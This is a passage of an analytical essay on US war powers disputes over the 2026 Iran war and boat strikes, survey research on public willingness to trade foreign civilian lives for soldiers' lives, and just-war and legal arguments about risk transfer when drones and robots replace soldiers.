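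According to the moral hazard argument, public opinion might restrain a government less when its own soldiers are safe. If the administration's reading prevails, the legal limit would disappear for the same operations. The effect would grow with technology, because the clock would no longer apply to any mission that moved from a pilot to a drone.

### Argued and voted on in 2026

In the war against Iran, the Trump administration tried a different argument for avoiding the 60-day limit. Thirteen Americans had died, so nobody could claim that the forces had been out of harm's way. On 30 April 2026, the war's 60th day, the Senate rejected a bid to end it by 47 votes to 50, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026). The next day Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities with Iran had "terminated" because the two countries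 had agreed a ceasefire in April. Jim Risch, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agreed that hostilities had not existed "for some time". Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator, replied that the war was at a different stage and might heat up again, according to CBS News' *Senate defeats 7th attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*. By then, American and Iranian forces had already exchanged fire in the Strait of Hormuz.

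In June the Senate reversed itself and adopted a House resolution by 50 votes to 48. Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*, notes that the two chambers had never before jointly directed a president to remove forces from hostilities under the 1973 law. The White House said the vote had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), and in practical terms it was right. The law originally let Congress order a withdrawal by a vote of both chambers, without the president's signature, but lawyers have widely regarded that power as unconstitutional since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a similar provision. To have legal force, a resolution has to go to the president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

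Merkley's warning proved correct within weeks. In July Trump notified Congress that military action against Iran had restarted (CBS News, *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers*, 2026). The Friends Committee on National Legislation describes an older tactic of treating each round of attacks as a separate event to restart the 60-day clock. If the clock did restart in July, it ran out in the first half of September. The House passed a second resolution in July and the Senate rejected a similar one (Associated Press, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). The Senate rejected another in September.

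The Senate has resisted the boat strikes less. In October 2025 it voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to stop them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Venezuela Boat Strikes Resolution Blocked by Republican Senators* (2025). The contrast with the Iran vote in June is only weak evidence that legislators object more when Americans are dying, because the Iran war was also much larger and more expensive, and the boat vote would have gone the other way if two senators had changed sides.

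The legal opinion behind the boat strikes remained secret well into 2026. The administration let members of Congress read it in November 2025, and one senator said it was "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil-rights group that sued for the opinion's release. On 30 September 2026 a federal judge in New York found that the Pentagon had treated the opinion as its working law on the strikes, and ordered the government to give it to him so that he could decide whether to publish it. The strikes had killed 234 people by then, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The order concerned secrecy and did not address the meaning of "hostilities".

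Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, observes that courts have mostly avoided war powers questions since 1945 and concludes that the War Powers Resolution now works mainly as a reporting requirement. That is a reason not to blame drones too much for the law's failure. The resolution did not stop a war in which Americans were dying, so it probably would not have stopped the boat strikes even with a better definition of hostilities.

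Defining "hostilities" would still matter because Congress's fast-track procedures for forcing a vote apply to resolutions about hostilities. Just Security warns that if the word does not cover remote strikes, a president could dismiss a resolution about them as defective. It favours writing a definition into the statute, as the bipartisan National Security Powers Act would do. In September 2026 four senior House Democrats introduced a resolution to end the boat strikes (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution*, 2026). The strikes were still going on at the start of December, when *Trump Admin Kills 6 in Boat Strike* (Zhang, 2026) reported another six deaths.

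## How people weigh their own soldiers against foreign civilians

In the invented example, bombing the town instead of assaulting it killed 2.5 more civilians for each soldier saved. Since 2014, researchers have put similar choices to thousands of people, mostly Americans, varying the numbers to see how much weight they give each group's lives. The results are mostly grim for civilians, but they also provide the best argument that uncrewed weapons could help them. If people accept civilian deaths to keep their own soldiers alive, they should have less reason to accept them once machines replace those soldiers.

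### Two hundred villagers

In August 2014 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino showed a large representative sample of Americans mock news stories about a Taliban chemical weapons laboratory in an Afghan village. American commanders could shell it, which would kill 200 civilians and put no Americans in danger, or send troops from house to house, which would spare the civilians but kill some of the soldiers. The stories differed only in the number of soldiers who would die, which ranged from 5 to 50.

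When an assault would cost 5 American lives, 50.5 percent of respondents chose it over shelling that would kill 200 villagers. The rest chose the shelling, which would kill 40 villagers for each soldier saved. When the assault would cost 50 American lives, nearly three quarters chose the shelling, the two researchers reported in an article for OpenGlobalRights. In the journal version, *Not Just a War Theory*, they concluded that most Americans will risk some soldiers to spare a larger number of foreign civilians, but are heavily biased towards the soldiers.

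Two other experiments in the same survey are more relevant to machines because both offered a choice between two air strikes, so the options did not differ in the danger to American soldiers. In one, the target was a meeting of Taliban leaders. A small strike had a 45 percent chance of success and would kill about 20 civilians, while a large one had a 90 percent chance and would kill 200. Even when respondents read that the leaders were low-ranking and that killing them would have little effect on the war, 44 percent chose the large strike. In the other experiment, the small strike would kill 20 civilians and the large one 500, and nearly two thirds chose the large one even when it would deliberately hit homes to frighten other villages. Many Americans evidently accept civilian deaths to hit a target, and replacing soldiers with machines does not change that motive.

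### Twenty thousand soldiers and an Iranian city

Sagan and Valentino's best-known experiment, from 2015, is modeled on the choice the United States faced against Japan in the summer of 1945. In its scenario, Iran has attacked American forces, and the United States has invaded but stalled after 10,000 American deaths. Pushing on to Tehran would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. The alternative is to deliberately kill civilians by bombing the city of Mashhad, to shock the government into surrender. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports that 67 percent supported a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 people, 55.6 percent supported a nuclear attack with the same toll, and 47.7 percent supported a nuclear attack that would kill 2 million.

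Sagan told Stanford News in 2017 that 60 percent of Americans would approve of killing the 2 million civilians. That figure is higher than the share who would choose the attack themselves because it measures approval of a president's decision. According to War on the Rocks, at least 59 percent would have backed the president whichever attack he ordered.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino inferred from these answers that Americans put their troops and war aims ahead of foreign civilians. But a respondent who chose the bomb might have wanted to save soldiers, win sooner or take revenge. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating these motives by varying the number of soldiers at stake. In the autumn of 2024 they gave 2,957 American adults a version of the same story in which continuing the war would kill 100, 1,000,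 8,000, 20,000 or 40,000 American troops. One version gave no number and described political tension and public opposition at home as the consequences of fighting on. In nearly every version, a nuclear strike would prevent any further American deaths.

When the story didn't mention soldiers' deaths, 13.8 percent of respondents preferred to drop a bomb that would kill 100,000 Iranians. More than 20 percent preferred it when it would save 100 soldiers, and 50 percent when it would save 40,000. Revenge mattered too. Slovic and colleagues scored respondents on eight attitudes that they regard as punitive, such as support for the death penalty, and the most punitive third were almost five times as likely as the least punitive third to choose the bomb. But even the most punitive respondents seemed to need soldiers' lives as a reason, since more than 40 percent of them chose the bomb to save 100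 soldiers and no more than 20 percent did when the story left out soldiers' deaths. Women were more willing than men to use the bomb in all ten surveys that gave a number of endangered troops, from 100 to 40,000, and less willing in the two that gave none.

| Survey and weapon | Civilians killed | Soldiers saved | Civilians per soldier | Chose the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan 2014, artillery | 200 | 5 | 40 | 49.5% |
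| Afghanistan 2014, artillery | 200 | 50 | 4 | nearly 75% |
| Iran 2015, conventional bombs | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 67% |
| Iran 2015, nuclear | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 | 56% |
| Iran 2015, nuclear | 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 48% |
| Iran 2024, nuclear | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Iran 2024, nuclear | 2,000,000 | 40,000 | 50 | 36% |

The ratio of deaths in the fourth column seems to matter surprisingly little. In 2015, raising the number of Iranian dead twentyfold reduced support for the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. Slovic and colleagues attribute this weak effect to "psychic numbing", the tendency of feelings not to grow in step with the number of victims. Their 2024 figures are lower, but that may not mean opinion has changed, since they surveyed paid online volunteers, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

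Comparing death tolls can reduce people's numbness to them, but this does not always benefit civilians. Slovic and colleagues later told all participants that there were two possible targets, one where a strike would kill 100,000 people and another where it would kill 2 million. Among those who had first seen only the deadlier strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. One of these participants wrote that the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain". A government that wants support for a drone strike could probably get a similar effect by comparing it with a heavier bombing that it never meant to carry out.

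### Why people protect their soldiers

*Inconstant Care* (Dill, Sagan and Valentino, 2023) used survey experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel to test whether people protect their own soldiers over foreign civilians out of self-interest, because they believe that soldiers never agreed to the danger, or because they value their own nation more. Nationalism and beliefs about consent helped to explain who favoured soldiers. Israelis were significantly more likely to favour them than Americans or Britons were, and they were also more nationalistic and less inclined to think that soldiers consent to the risk. Israel has conscription, while the other two countries rely on volunteers.

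Other research also suggests that consent matters. People in France, Israel, Britain and the United States back a military operation more when they think the soldiers favour it, according to *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*. Some of the Americans who decided against the nuclear strike in 2024 also cited consent. One wrote that the two armies "know what they've signed up for" and that the civilians had no such choice.

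These motives lead to different predictions about machines. If people care whether soldiers consented to fight, uncrewed forces remove that concern, and foreign civilians should benefit most when machines replace conscripts, whom the public is most anxious to protect. But nationalism does not depend on soldiers being at risk. *Weighing Lives in War* describes an experiment about a fictional American operation in Afghanistan. In it, Americans accepted the accidental deaths of foreign civilians much more readily than those of American civilians, and the deaths of Afghans more readily than those of people from a neutral country such as India. They were also less willing to risk soldiers for foreigners than for Americans. Many valued compatriots this much more even though they recognised that doing so was morally problematic. A public that discounts Afghan lives will probably still discount them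 when drones do the fighting.

### When respondents have more to weigh

An experiment with two options and one number makes people choose between soldiers and civilians, but most real decisions involve more than that. In *Attitudes toward the Use of Force*, Dill and Schubiger therefore used a conjoint experiment, in which a computer builds each option from randomly chosen features so that researchers can estimate the weight of each feature separately. In August 2017 they asked 3,000 Americans to imagine that the United States had invaded Esor, an invented country that harbours terrorists. Respondents chose between pairs of attacks and between pairs of strategies for the whole war, with some choosing attacks first and others strategies first.

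The attacks involved no American casualties, because planned air attacks seldom endanger the people who carry them out. The civilian toll mattered most. Respondents were 31 percentage points less likely to choose an attack that would kill about 2,000 civilians than one that would kill almost none. A crucial contribution to victory raised an attack's chance of being chosen by 20 points, and a military target instead of a civilian official raised it by 8 to 10. Although Dill and Schubiger never mentioned law, these choices fit the legal rules that attackers must aim only at military targets and keep civilian harm as low as possible. They fit less well with a school of moral philosophy that gives less protection to civilians who help an unjust war effort, since such help made almost no difference to respondents.

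When the strategies included American deaths, the order of respondents' concerns changed. They were 32.5 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that would kill 200,000 American troops than one that would kill 200. Raising the civilian toll from 3,000 to 3 million reduced the likelihood by about 20 points, as much as raising American deaths from 200 to 20,000. This seems to imply that respondents weighed one American death as heavily as 150 foreign civilian deaths. That ratio is uncertain, because respondents saw each toll in tenfold steps and may have reacted to whether a number was high or low for its kind. Comparing the highest tolls instead suggests a much smaller preference for soldiers, with the American toll weighing about 1.6 times as much as the civilian one.

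Dill and Schubiger observe that attitudes come close to the law when soldiers are not at risk and become more self-interested when soldiers' lives are at stake. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that replacing soldiers with machines will benefit civilians, but they did not design the study to test that. The attacks in one task killed at most about 2,200 civilians, while the strategies in the other killed at least 3,000, and the tasks also differed in most other features.

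### Evidence of stronger concern

Johns and Davies (2019), in *Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action*, found that people care about foreign civilians without any prompting about right and wrong. They ran four experiments on representative samples, two in both Britain and the United States and two in Britain only, and varied the civilian death toll in stories about Western military action. Higher tolls moderately reduced support in all four. The victims' religion and strongly humanising descriptions of them made little difference. The effect of the number of deaths seems at odds with psychic numbing, though the tolls in a nuclear scenario are much larger.

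Earlier polls had similar results, but Johns and Davies rightly distrust many of them, because people who are given only one argument tend to answer as it suggests. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found a 17-point drop in approval when their question added that an operation would cause 2,000 civilian deaths. Public reactions to real wars have been mixed. In one poll, 92 percent of Americans had heard about the 1991 bombing of the Amirya shelter in Baghdad, yet support for the Gulf War did not fall. Support for the Iraq War did fall after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib appeared in 2004. The researcher Roblin, whose work Inkstick's *Deep Dive* describes, thinks the cause was an instinctive revulsion at cruelty to people who could not defend themselves.

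None of this contradicts Sagan and Valentino's Iran study, because Johns and Davies measured how much people dislike civilian deaths, while the Iran study measured what people will give up to prevent them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter challenged the Iran study more directly in a 2019 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, *Americans Oppose Killing Civilians. Reports Saying Otherwise Are Wrong*. The following year, she and Alexander Montgomery published a replication and reported that support for bombing the city fell when the survey also had people think about the ethics and law of killing civilians. Sagan and Valentino held to their view in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, where they call the public's commitment to sparing civilians "shallow" when Americans feel provoked and soldiers' lives are at stake.

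The disagreement is partly about whether to treat people's first reaction or their answer after reflection as their real view. In a war, people would hear about both the soldiers and the law, and neither survey shows which would have the more lasting effect. About 70 percent of all choices in the 2024 results were to continue the ground war, which counts against the harshest reading of the public.

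### Taking the soldiers out of the choice

Uncrewed forces can make people kinder to foreign civilians only if protecting soldiers is a large part of why people accept civilian deaths. The Iran experiment suggests that it is, because support for the bomb fell from 50 to 13.8 percent when soldiers' deaths were not mentioned. Support may be even lower when no soldiers are at risk, since many respondents probably assumed that a ground war would kill soldiers. The 44 percent who would kill 180 extra Afghans for a target of little value are evidence against this explanation.

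The machines must also work. If a robot assault is less likely to succeed than a bombing, the public again faces a choice between a 45 and a 90 percent chance of success, and many people will choose the bombing. The 28 armed robots that Russian drones stopped in 2026 would not have changed their minds. Money seems a smaller obstacle. In Dill and Schubiger's experiment, a war that cost 36 percent of national income each year instead of 1 percent lost only 8 percentage points of support, so it is hard to imagine the public wanting to kill villagers to save the price of a robot.

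The hardest condition to meet may be that no one on the attacker's side remains in danger. Walsh and Schulzke argue that drones make people more sensitive to civilian deaths, because people expect a weapon with a reputation for precision to spare bystanders and so see each death as an avoidable mistake. In 2013 they tested this with four versions of a story about an American attack on insurgents in Pakistan. Two described precise strikes, one by drones and the other by crewed aircraft that the insurgents could not shoot at, and said that 3 percent of those killed in similar strikes had been civilians. The other two described less accurate bombing and put the civilian share of deaths at 35 or 50 percent. The researchers then told all respondents that the attack had killed some civilians and asked how much the United States should pay the families.

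Respondents suggested about $30,000 after the drone strike and a little under $27,000 after the equally precise strike by crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that concern for civilians weakens when Americans face even a slight risk. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one answer, because the two groups did not differ in their support for the attack, their surprise at the deaths or their wish for an apology. The crews in the story were also nearly as safe as drone pilots, so the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect of danger. If Walsh and Schulzke are right, however, a force like Ukraine's, whose drone operators the enemy hunts, would gain little of the extra concern for civilians.

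Their second experiment used only drones. Support for strikes in Yemen fell when the attackers could not be sure that all the victims would be fighters, and this uncertainty affected support more than whether the insurgents threatened the United States. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) also compares only drone strikes, which differ in how a country uses them and who sets the limits that protect civilians. Such studies show that people care who dies in a drone strike, but they cannot show whether people care more than they would if soldiers were at risk.

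None of these experiments tested the question directly. A small change to Sagan and Valentino's village story, sending robots instead of soldiers from house to house, would test it. A straight line through their two results predicts that 47 percent of respondents would still choose to shell the village if no Americans would die in the assault. The real figure is probably much lower, since the shelling would no longer save anybody. It would depend on how much respondents trusted the robots and how many wanted the villagers punished.

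Uncrewed weapons might benefit civilians even if public opinion never changed. Dill, Sagan and Valentino point out that planned air operations in Afghanistan rarely killed many civilians at once, and that strikes to rescue troops under fire were much more likely to kill them. An officer whose robot comes under fire can abandon it instead of calling in a strike. Officers don't have that option when local allies do the fighting on the ground, because those allies come under fire too.

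## Whether attackers owe civilians some risk of their own

Nearly three quarters of the Americans in Sagan and Valentino's survey would have shelled an Afghan village to avoid losing 50 soldiers. Their answers don't settle whether that would have been right, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians. Some also argue that soldiers who run no risk have no right to kill enemy soldiers, even when no civilians are nearby.

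### Killing without being in danger

Paul Kahn, a law professor at Yale, argued this in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). He starts from an odd fact about war, which is that soldiers may kill people who have done nothing wrong. An enemy conscript may oppose the war and fight only to stay out of prison, yet shooting him is not murder. Kahn's explanation runs like this:

1. Governments decide on wars, so the soldiers on both sides are innocent of the decision. Guilt therefore cannot be what makes an enemy soldier a legitimate target.
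2. Danger does. Soldiers have a right to harm their opponents only while both sides "stand in a relationship of mutual risk", because each is then defending himself.
3. Civilians threaten nobody, which is why soldiers may not attack them.
4. Soldiers who can kill without being in danger are not defending themselves.
5. They therefore lose the soldier's licence to kill and may use force only as police officers do.

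Police officers may use force only against suspected wrongdoers, and may kill only to stop an immediate threat to someone's life. Kahn's paradox is that every government tries to keep its soldiers safe, but the safer they are, the weaker its right to kill becomes. Kahn also predicted that enemies who cannot reach the soldiers will attack civilians instead.

Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War* makes the argument more plausible by applying it to the war as a whole instead of to each soldier. Kaempf grants that perfectly equal wars have hardly ever existed, and requires only that both sides run some real risk overall. He thinks the United States began to move away from that condition in 1991. On this version, a Ukrainian drone pilot may kill as any soldier may, and so may the crew of an American MQ-9 over Iran, since Americans died in that war too.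 The strikes on alleged drug boats are harder to defend. If Kahn is right, the official argument that no American was in harm's way is self-defeating, because people in no danger may not kill as soldiers do and should arrest the boats' crews instead.

Most officers would reject Kahn's second premise. *Killing from a Safe Distance* (Olsthoorn 2022) describes the dominant military view that war is not a sport and commanders should want the odds to be as unfair as possible. Soldiers do sometimes spare an easy target, as the poet Robert Graves recalled doing when he saw a German soldier bathing. But the rules of war did not require him to hold fire, and nobody treats killing by ambush or artillery as murder. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff holds that asymmetry alone wrongs nobody. Suppose a rifleman may lawfully shoot a soldier in the opposite trench, then gets behind a thick wall, and later moves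 a mile back. Kahn would have to say which of these steps made the killing murder.

The premise also leaves out the defence of others. A drone pilot in Nevada who kills a mortar crew may be protecting infantry on the ground, just as a police marksman protects a hostage.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, reaches the opposite conclusion from Kahn. As Olsthoorn reports it, Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk forbids a commander to expose subordinates to lethal danger unless the danger helps to achieve a good end in a way that safer means cannot. Strawser concludes that armies are obliged to use drones, not merely allowed to, provided that the mission is just and the protection does not make the soldiers less able to act justly. The duty is therefore to reduce risk, and it does not require a commander to use a safer weapon that kills more civilians.

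Robert Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, has some sympathy for Kahn but doubts that armies can behave like police. If a hostile force has gathered in a camp near a border and has not yet attacked, an army at war could bomb the camp. Police may not bomb a building full of people planning a killing spree, so they must try to arrest them or wait until the killing starts. Fighters who would rather die than surrender will resist arrest, which puts the stronger side back in danger and may well kill more people on both sides. The stronger side had to follow the policing rule only while that side was safe, so following the rule removes the reason for it.

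Simpson adds that technology could remove this objection. He was writing about enhanced soldiers who could make arrests in little danger, but the same would apply to a robot that can walk into the camp and take prisoners. Part of Kahn's argument still holds here, though that part concerns the threat the target poses more than the risk the attacker runs. If an army can capture people at no risk to anyone, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to kill them.

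### Warning the people in the cellar

Soldiers have no right to attack civilians at all, but they do kill them as a side effect of attacking other things. The traditional doctrine of double effect allows this if the soldiers aim at a military target, do not intend the civilian deaths, and expect the harm to be in proportion to the gain. The American philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought this too easy to satisfy, since a pilot could comply by having the right intentions while dropping the same bomb. He wanted soldiers to actively try not to kill civilians and to accept some risk to themselves.

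Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier of the First World War whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first, in case there were civilians inside, although any Germans there could then have come out shooting. Walzer thought Richards was simply fighting well, not being heroic.

In *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, the legal philosopher Luban (2011) puts invented numbers on the case. He supposes that one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, and that Richards has an even chance of death or injury if he warns one that does. His risk from shouting a warning is then 5 percent. If he throws the grenade without a warning, any civilians inside are certain to be hurt. Luban divides the danger a choice adds for civilians by the danger it removes for soldiers, which gives a "risk transfer ratio" of 20 to 1. Strictly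 it should be 18 to 1, because one cellar in ten contains no civilians, but either way staying silent adds far more danger for civilians than it removes for soldiers. The example also shows how soldiers can misjudge their danger, by asking what would happen if the enemy were in the cellar and forgetting how rarely the enemy is there.

Luban thinks the ratio of extra civilian deaths to soldiers saved may never exceed one, because soldiers' and civilians' lives are worth the same. Bombing the invented town killed 2.5 extra civilians for each soldier saved, so he would forbid it. He also thinks soldiers should often accept ratios well below one, for two reasons. The first is that their own violence creates the danger. A blasting contractor whose explosives go wrong may not run away and leave bystanders to cope, even if the accident was nobody's fault. The second is that some professions, such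 as firefighting, include risk. Luban asked several American officers who taught ethics at West Point, and one with combat experience in Iraq insisted that a soldier "must not treat his own life as more valuable" than a civilian's. Luban admits that this sample is small and untypical.

A ratio alone cannot determine how much risk attackers must accept. If shouting a warning gave Richards a 50 percent chance of death or injury, Luban would not blame him for staying silent, however many civilians were in the cellar. Walzer and Luban both decline to say where the limit lies between 5 and 50 percent.

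### Our soldiers or their civilians

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, ranked these duties differently in 2005. They put the safety of a state's soldiers below that of its own civilians and of anyone in territory it effectively controls, but above that of all other civilians. They argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript, so the state must justify putting his life at risk. In their view, the welfare of foreigners outside the state's control does not justify that risk.

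Walzer and the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit argued against this ranking in 2009, after a war in Gaza that killed ten Israeli soldiers and more than a thousand Palestinians. They imagined that the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had captured Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the border, and was using the people there as human shields. The captives are Israelis in one version, and in others they are foreign volunteers, foreign protesters against Israel, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in. Margalit and Walzer argued that Israeli soldiers should take the same care in every version, and that an army should always fight as if the civilians nearby were its own.

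Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books (2009) that the kibbutz example was a straw man, because a kibbutz in Israel would call for police methods. For territory outside Israel's control, they accepted Walzer's demand that soldiers bear a cost to spare civilians, but denied that "cost" had to mean danger. They pointed out that in Gaza Israel had dropped leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning calls. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it is attacking, and that some people always stay behind after a warning because they are old or ill or have nowhere to go.

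Two political scientists at the Hebrew University took opposing sides in letters. Zeev Sternhell described how Israeli tank shells hit the home of a Gaza doctor, Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. The defence ministry blamed the doctor for ignoring warnings to leave, but Sternhell asked where the family could have gone when troops treated anyone moving outdoors as a target. Avineri (2009) thought it "preposterous" to expect a government to endanger its soldiers as much for enemy civilians as for its own. Margalit and Walzer replied that they expected something narrower, because a state must protect its own people from every attack but foreigners only from its own attacks.

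That reply deals with Avineri but not with the objections that Sloane, a law professor, raises in *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality*. He observes that North Korea's rulers would readily sacrifice their own civilians, so the "as if" rule would let them sacrifice other people's too. He adds that most people think a state may favour its own civilians to some degree, and that no army has ever followed the rule. NATO would probably not have bombed as it did over Kosovo if the civilians below had been its own citizens.

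The North Korean example shows that the rule needs a minimum that does not depend on how a government treats its own people. Sloane's other objections are weaker. Luban answers the partiality objection by separating the care soldiers owe everyone from the extra risks they may choose to run for their compatriots. A tourist, for example, must drive as carefully around foreign pedestrians as around those at home. NATO would have fought differently over Brussels, which is a good reason to doubt that it took enough care over Belgrade.

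Luban points out an odd consequence of Kasher and Yadlin's ranking. If soldiers may protect themselves first because they are citizens, then a foreigner serving in the same army must take more risks than they do. Conscription is a better reason to let soldiers protect themselves first. A letter in The New York Review of Books objected that most Israeli soldiers are civilians bearing arms, who have not accepted death as an occupational risk. But a family whose house is in the line of fire has not accepted that risk either, and the soldiers brought the weapons that endanger them.

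### What the law requires

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, though Luban says its rule on proportionality has become customary law, which binds even states that have not joined. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and warn them unless circumstances do not permit it. Even then, they may not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty does not distinguish between one side's civilians and the other's.

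The treaty also does not say how much danger soldiers must accept, so lawyers argue about the role of force protection. Force protection can limit what counts as a feasible precaution. During the negotiations, some governments took "feasible" to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including the success of the operation. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought this too broad, because a commander could then invoke success to excuse almost anything. But a precaution cannot become infeasible just because it adds a little danger for soldiers, since the duty would then have no practical effect.

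Force protection may also count as part of the military advantage that is weighed against civilian harm. The Red Cross's commentary describes military advantage as ground gained or enemy forces weakened, which does not obviously include the attackers' own safety. Luban does count soldiers' lives, but holds that an attack can never justify killing more civilians than the number of soldiers it saves. He reads this limit into the word "excessive". The rule is morally attractive, but the treaty gives no ratio, and Sloane is right that commanders have to compare things with no common unit. The International Criminal Court's founding statute is looser still, because it makes an attack a crime only if the harm was "clearly" excessive compared with the "overall" advantage.

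Luban is firmer that political reasons for avoiding casualties don't count as a military advantage. A government may need to avoid losses among its own troops to keep its voters' support, but if that counted, the country whose public was least willing to accept losses would have the widest licence to kill foreigners.

### When the soldier is a machine

Much of this argument is about how to weigh a soldier's life, but using an uncrewed system may put no soldier's life at risk. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that a robot does not need to protect itself and its commander can sacrifice it if necessary, so it can hold fire when it is unsure whom it is facing. A robot in Frank Richards's place could shout a warning at every cellar door without putting Richards in danger.

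Arkin presents this as an argument for autonomous weapons, but it applies equally to remotely controlled robots. The restraint is possible because no soldier is present, whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

Walzer treats soldiers' acceptance of risk as the sign that they mean to spare civilians, but Olsthoorn notes that drone crews cannot give that sign. It would be absurd to send a crewed aircraft that endangers both its pilot and the people below just to prove the pilot's good faith. It makes more sense to ask attackers to do what would actually spare civilians, such as spending more time over the target or accepting the loss of a machine. Kasher and Yadlin should agree, since they said that a sacrifice need not involve danger. They also ranked soldiers above foreign civilians because soldiers are citizens, a reason that does not apply to robots.

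A commander may still cite force protection if losing the robot would put people in danger, for example when it is leading a patrol or covering a gap through which the enemy could reach a camp. The commander should then count only the danger to those people.

Luban distinguishes a soldier as a person from a soldier as a military "asset," and he objects to counting the same soldier twice, once as each. A robot is only an asset, so its commander can justify protecting it only by what it will do for the mission or for other people.

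Armies that face less risk will not necessarily take more care to spare civilians. Walzer worries that the ease of using drones tempts governments to relax the rules for using them, according to a summary by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

### A fairness test

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller ask whether armies may use autonomous weapons that will sometimes kill civilians by mistake. They hold that saving many people does not by itself justify victimising a few, so they reject what they see as Arkin's approach of simply counting lives. They start from engineering, where nobody is to blame for the deaths if a flood of a size expected once in 300 years destroys a properly built bridge. Simpson and Müller ask whether robots can have a similar margin for error, or whether someone must be to blame for every civilian a robot kills.

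The objection to any margin concerns risk transfer. Robots make one country's soldiers safe, while the other country's civilians face a new danger that they never agreed to and gain nothing from. Simpson and Müller test this objection with a principle from the philosopher James Lenman, which requires people who impose a risk to take precautions for the sake of each person exposed to it and to be able to justify the result to each of them. They compare four policies for 20 million people, each of whom starts with a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

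| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | No risk for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves more lives than E by making a million people five times less safe, which nobody could justify to them. G makes everyone safer than before, though some benefit more than others. H would be fairer than G because it spreads the same benefit evenly. Nothing like H is available in war, because robots take soldiers out of danger entirely but cannot do the same for civilians.

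So the question is whether robots in war resemble F or G. Simpson and Müller call the civilians' risk of unjust death from an all-human army r1, and their risk from an army that includes robots r2. If r2 is lower than r1, robots resemble G, and the complaint that civilians gain nothing is false. They are like villagers below a new dam, who face a new danger that it will burst but are less likely to drown than when the river flooded freely. An army may therefore use robots only if they meet two conditions:

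1. r2 is lower than r1.
2. r2 is as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller allow no increase in civilians' risk to protect soldiers, so they side with Walzer against Kasher and Yadlin. They expect some robots to meet this standard, for example those used underwater or on patrols that attack only armoured vehicles.

The test is a good one, but r1 depends on which method an all-human army would have used. Such an army can take the invented town by assault, which kills 10 civilians, or by bombing, which kills 60. Robots that killed 50 would pass if the army would otherwise have bombed and fail if it would have sent infantry. An army could therefore pass by comparing its robots with the most harmful method it might have used. The test should instead use the least harmful method that soldiers could reasonably have carried out.

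The test also compares average risks, although Lenman's principle is about the risk to each person. Simpson and Müller suggest using robots to hunt the Islamic State group's pick-up trucks with mounted guns. The robots might be safer than bombers for most Syrians but more dangerous for a farmer with pipes in the back of his truck. For him the robots would be policy F. The test does not count the wars that robots might make more likely either, an objection that Simpson and Müller call serious and leave open.

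### A car at a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a car with two people in it drives towards a military checkpoint, ignoring a sign and a warning shot. It may be carrying a bomb, or the driver may be frightened or may not have understood. If the guards fire, both people in the car die, but if they hold fire and there is a bomb, everyone at the barrier dies.

The legal question is mainly who is in the car. The guards must do everything feasible to find out, and in case of doubt they must presume that people are civilians. Luban's limit of one civilian for each soldier gives a rough moral measure of how sure they should be. With three soldiers at the barrier, two people in the car and a 10 percent chance of a bomb, firing saves an expected 0.3 soldiers and kills an expected 1.8 innocent people, or six for each soldier. The two numbers are equal at a 40 percent chance of a bomb.

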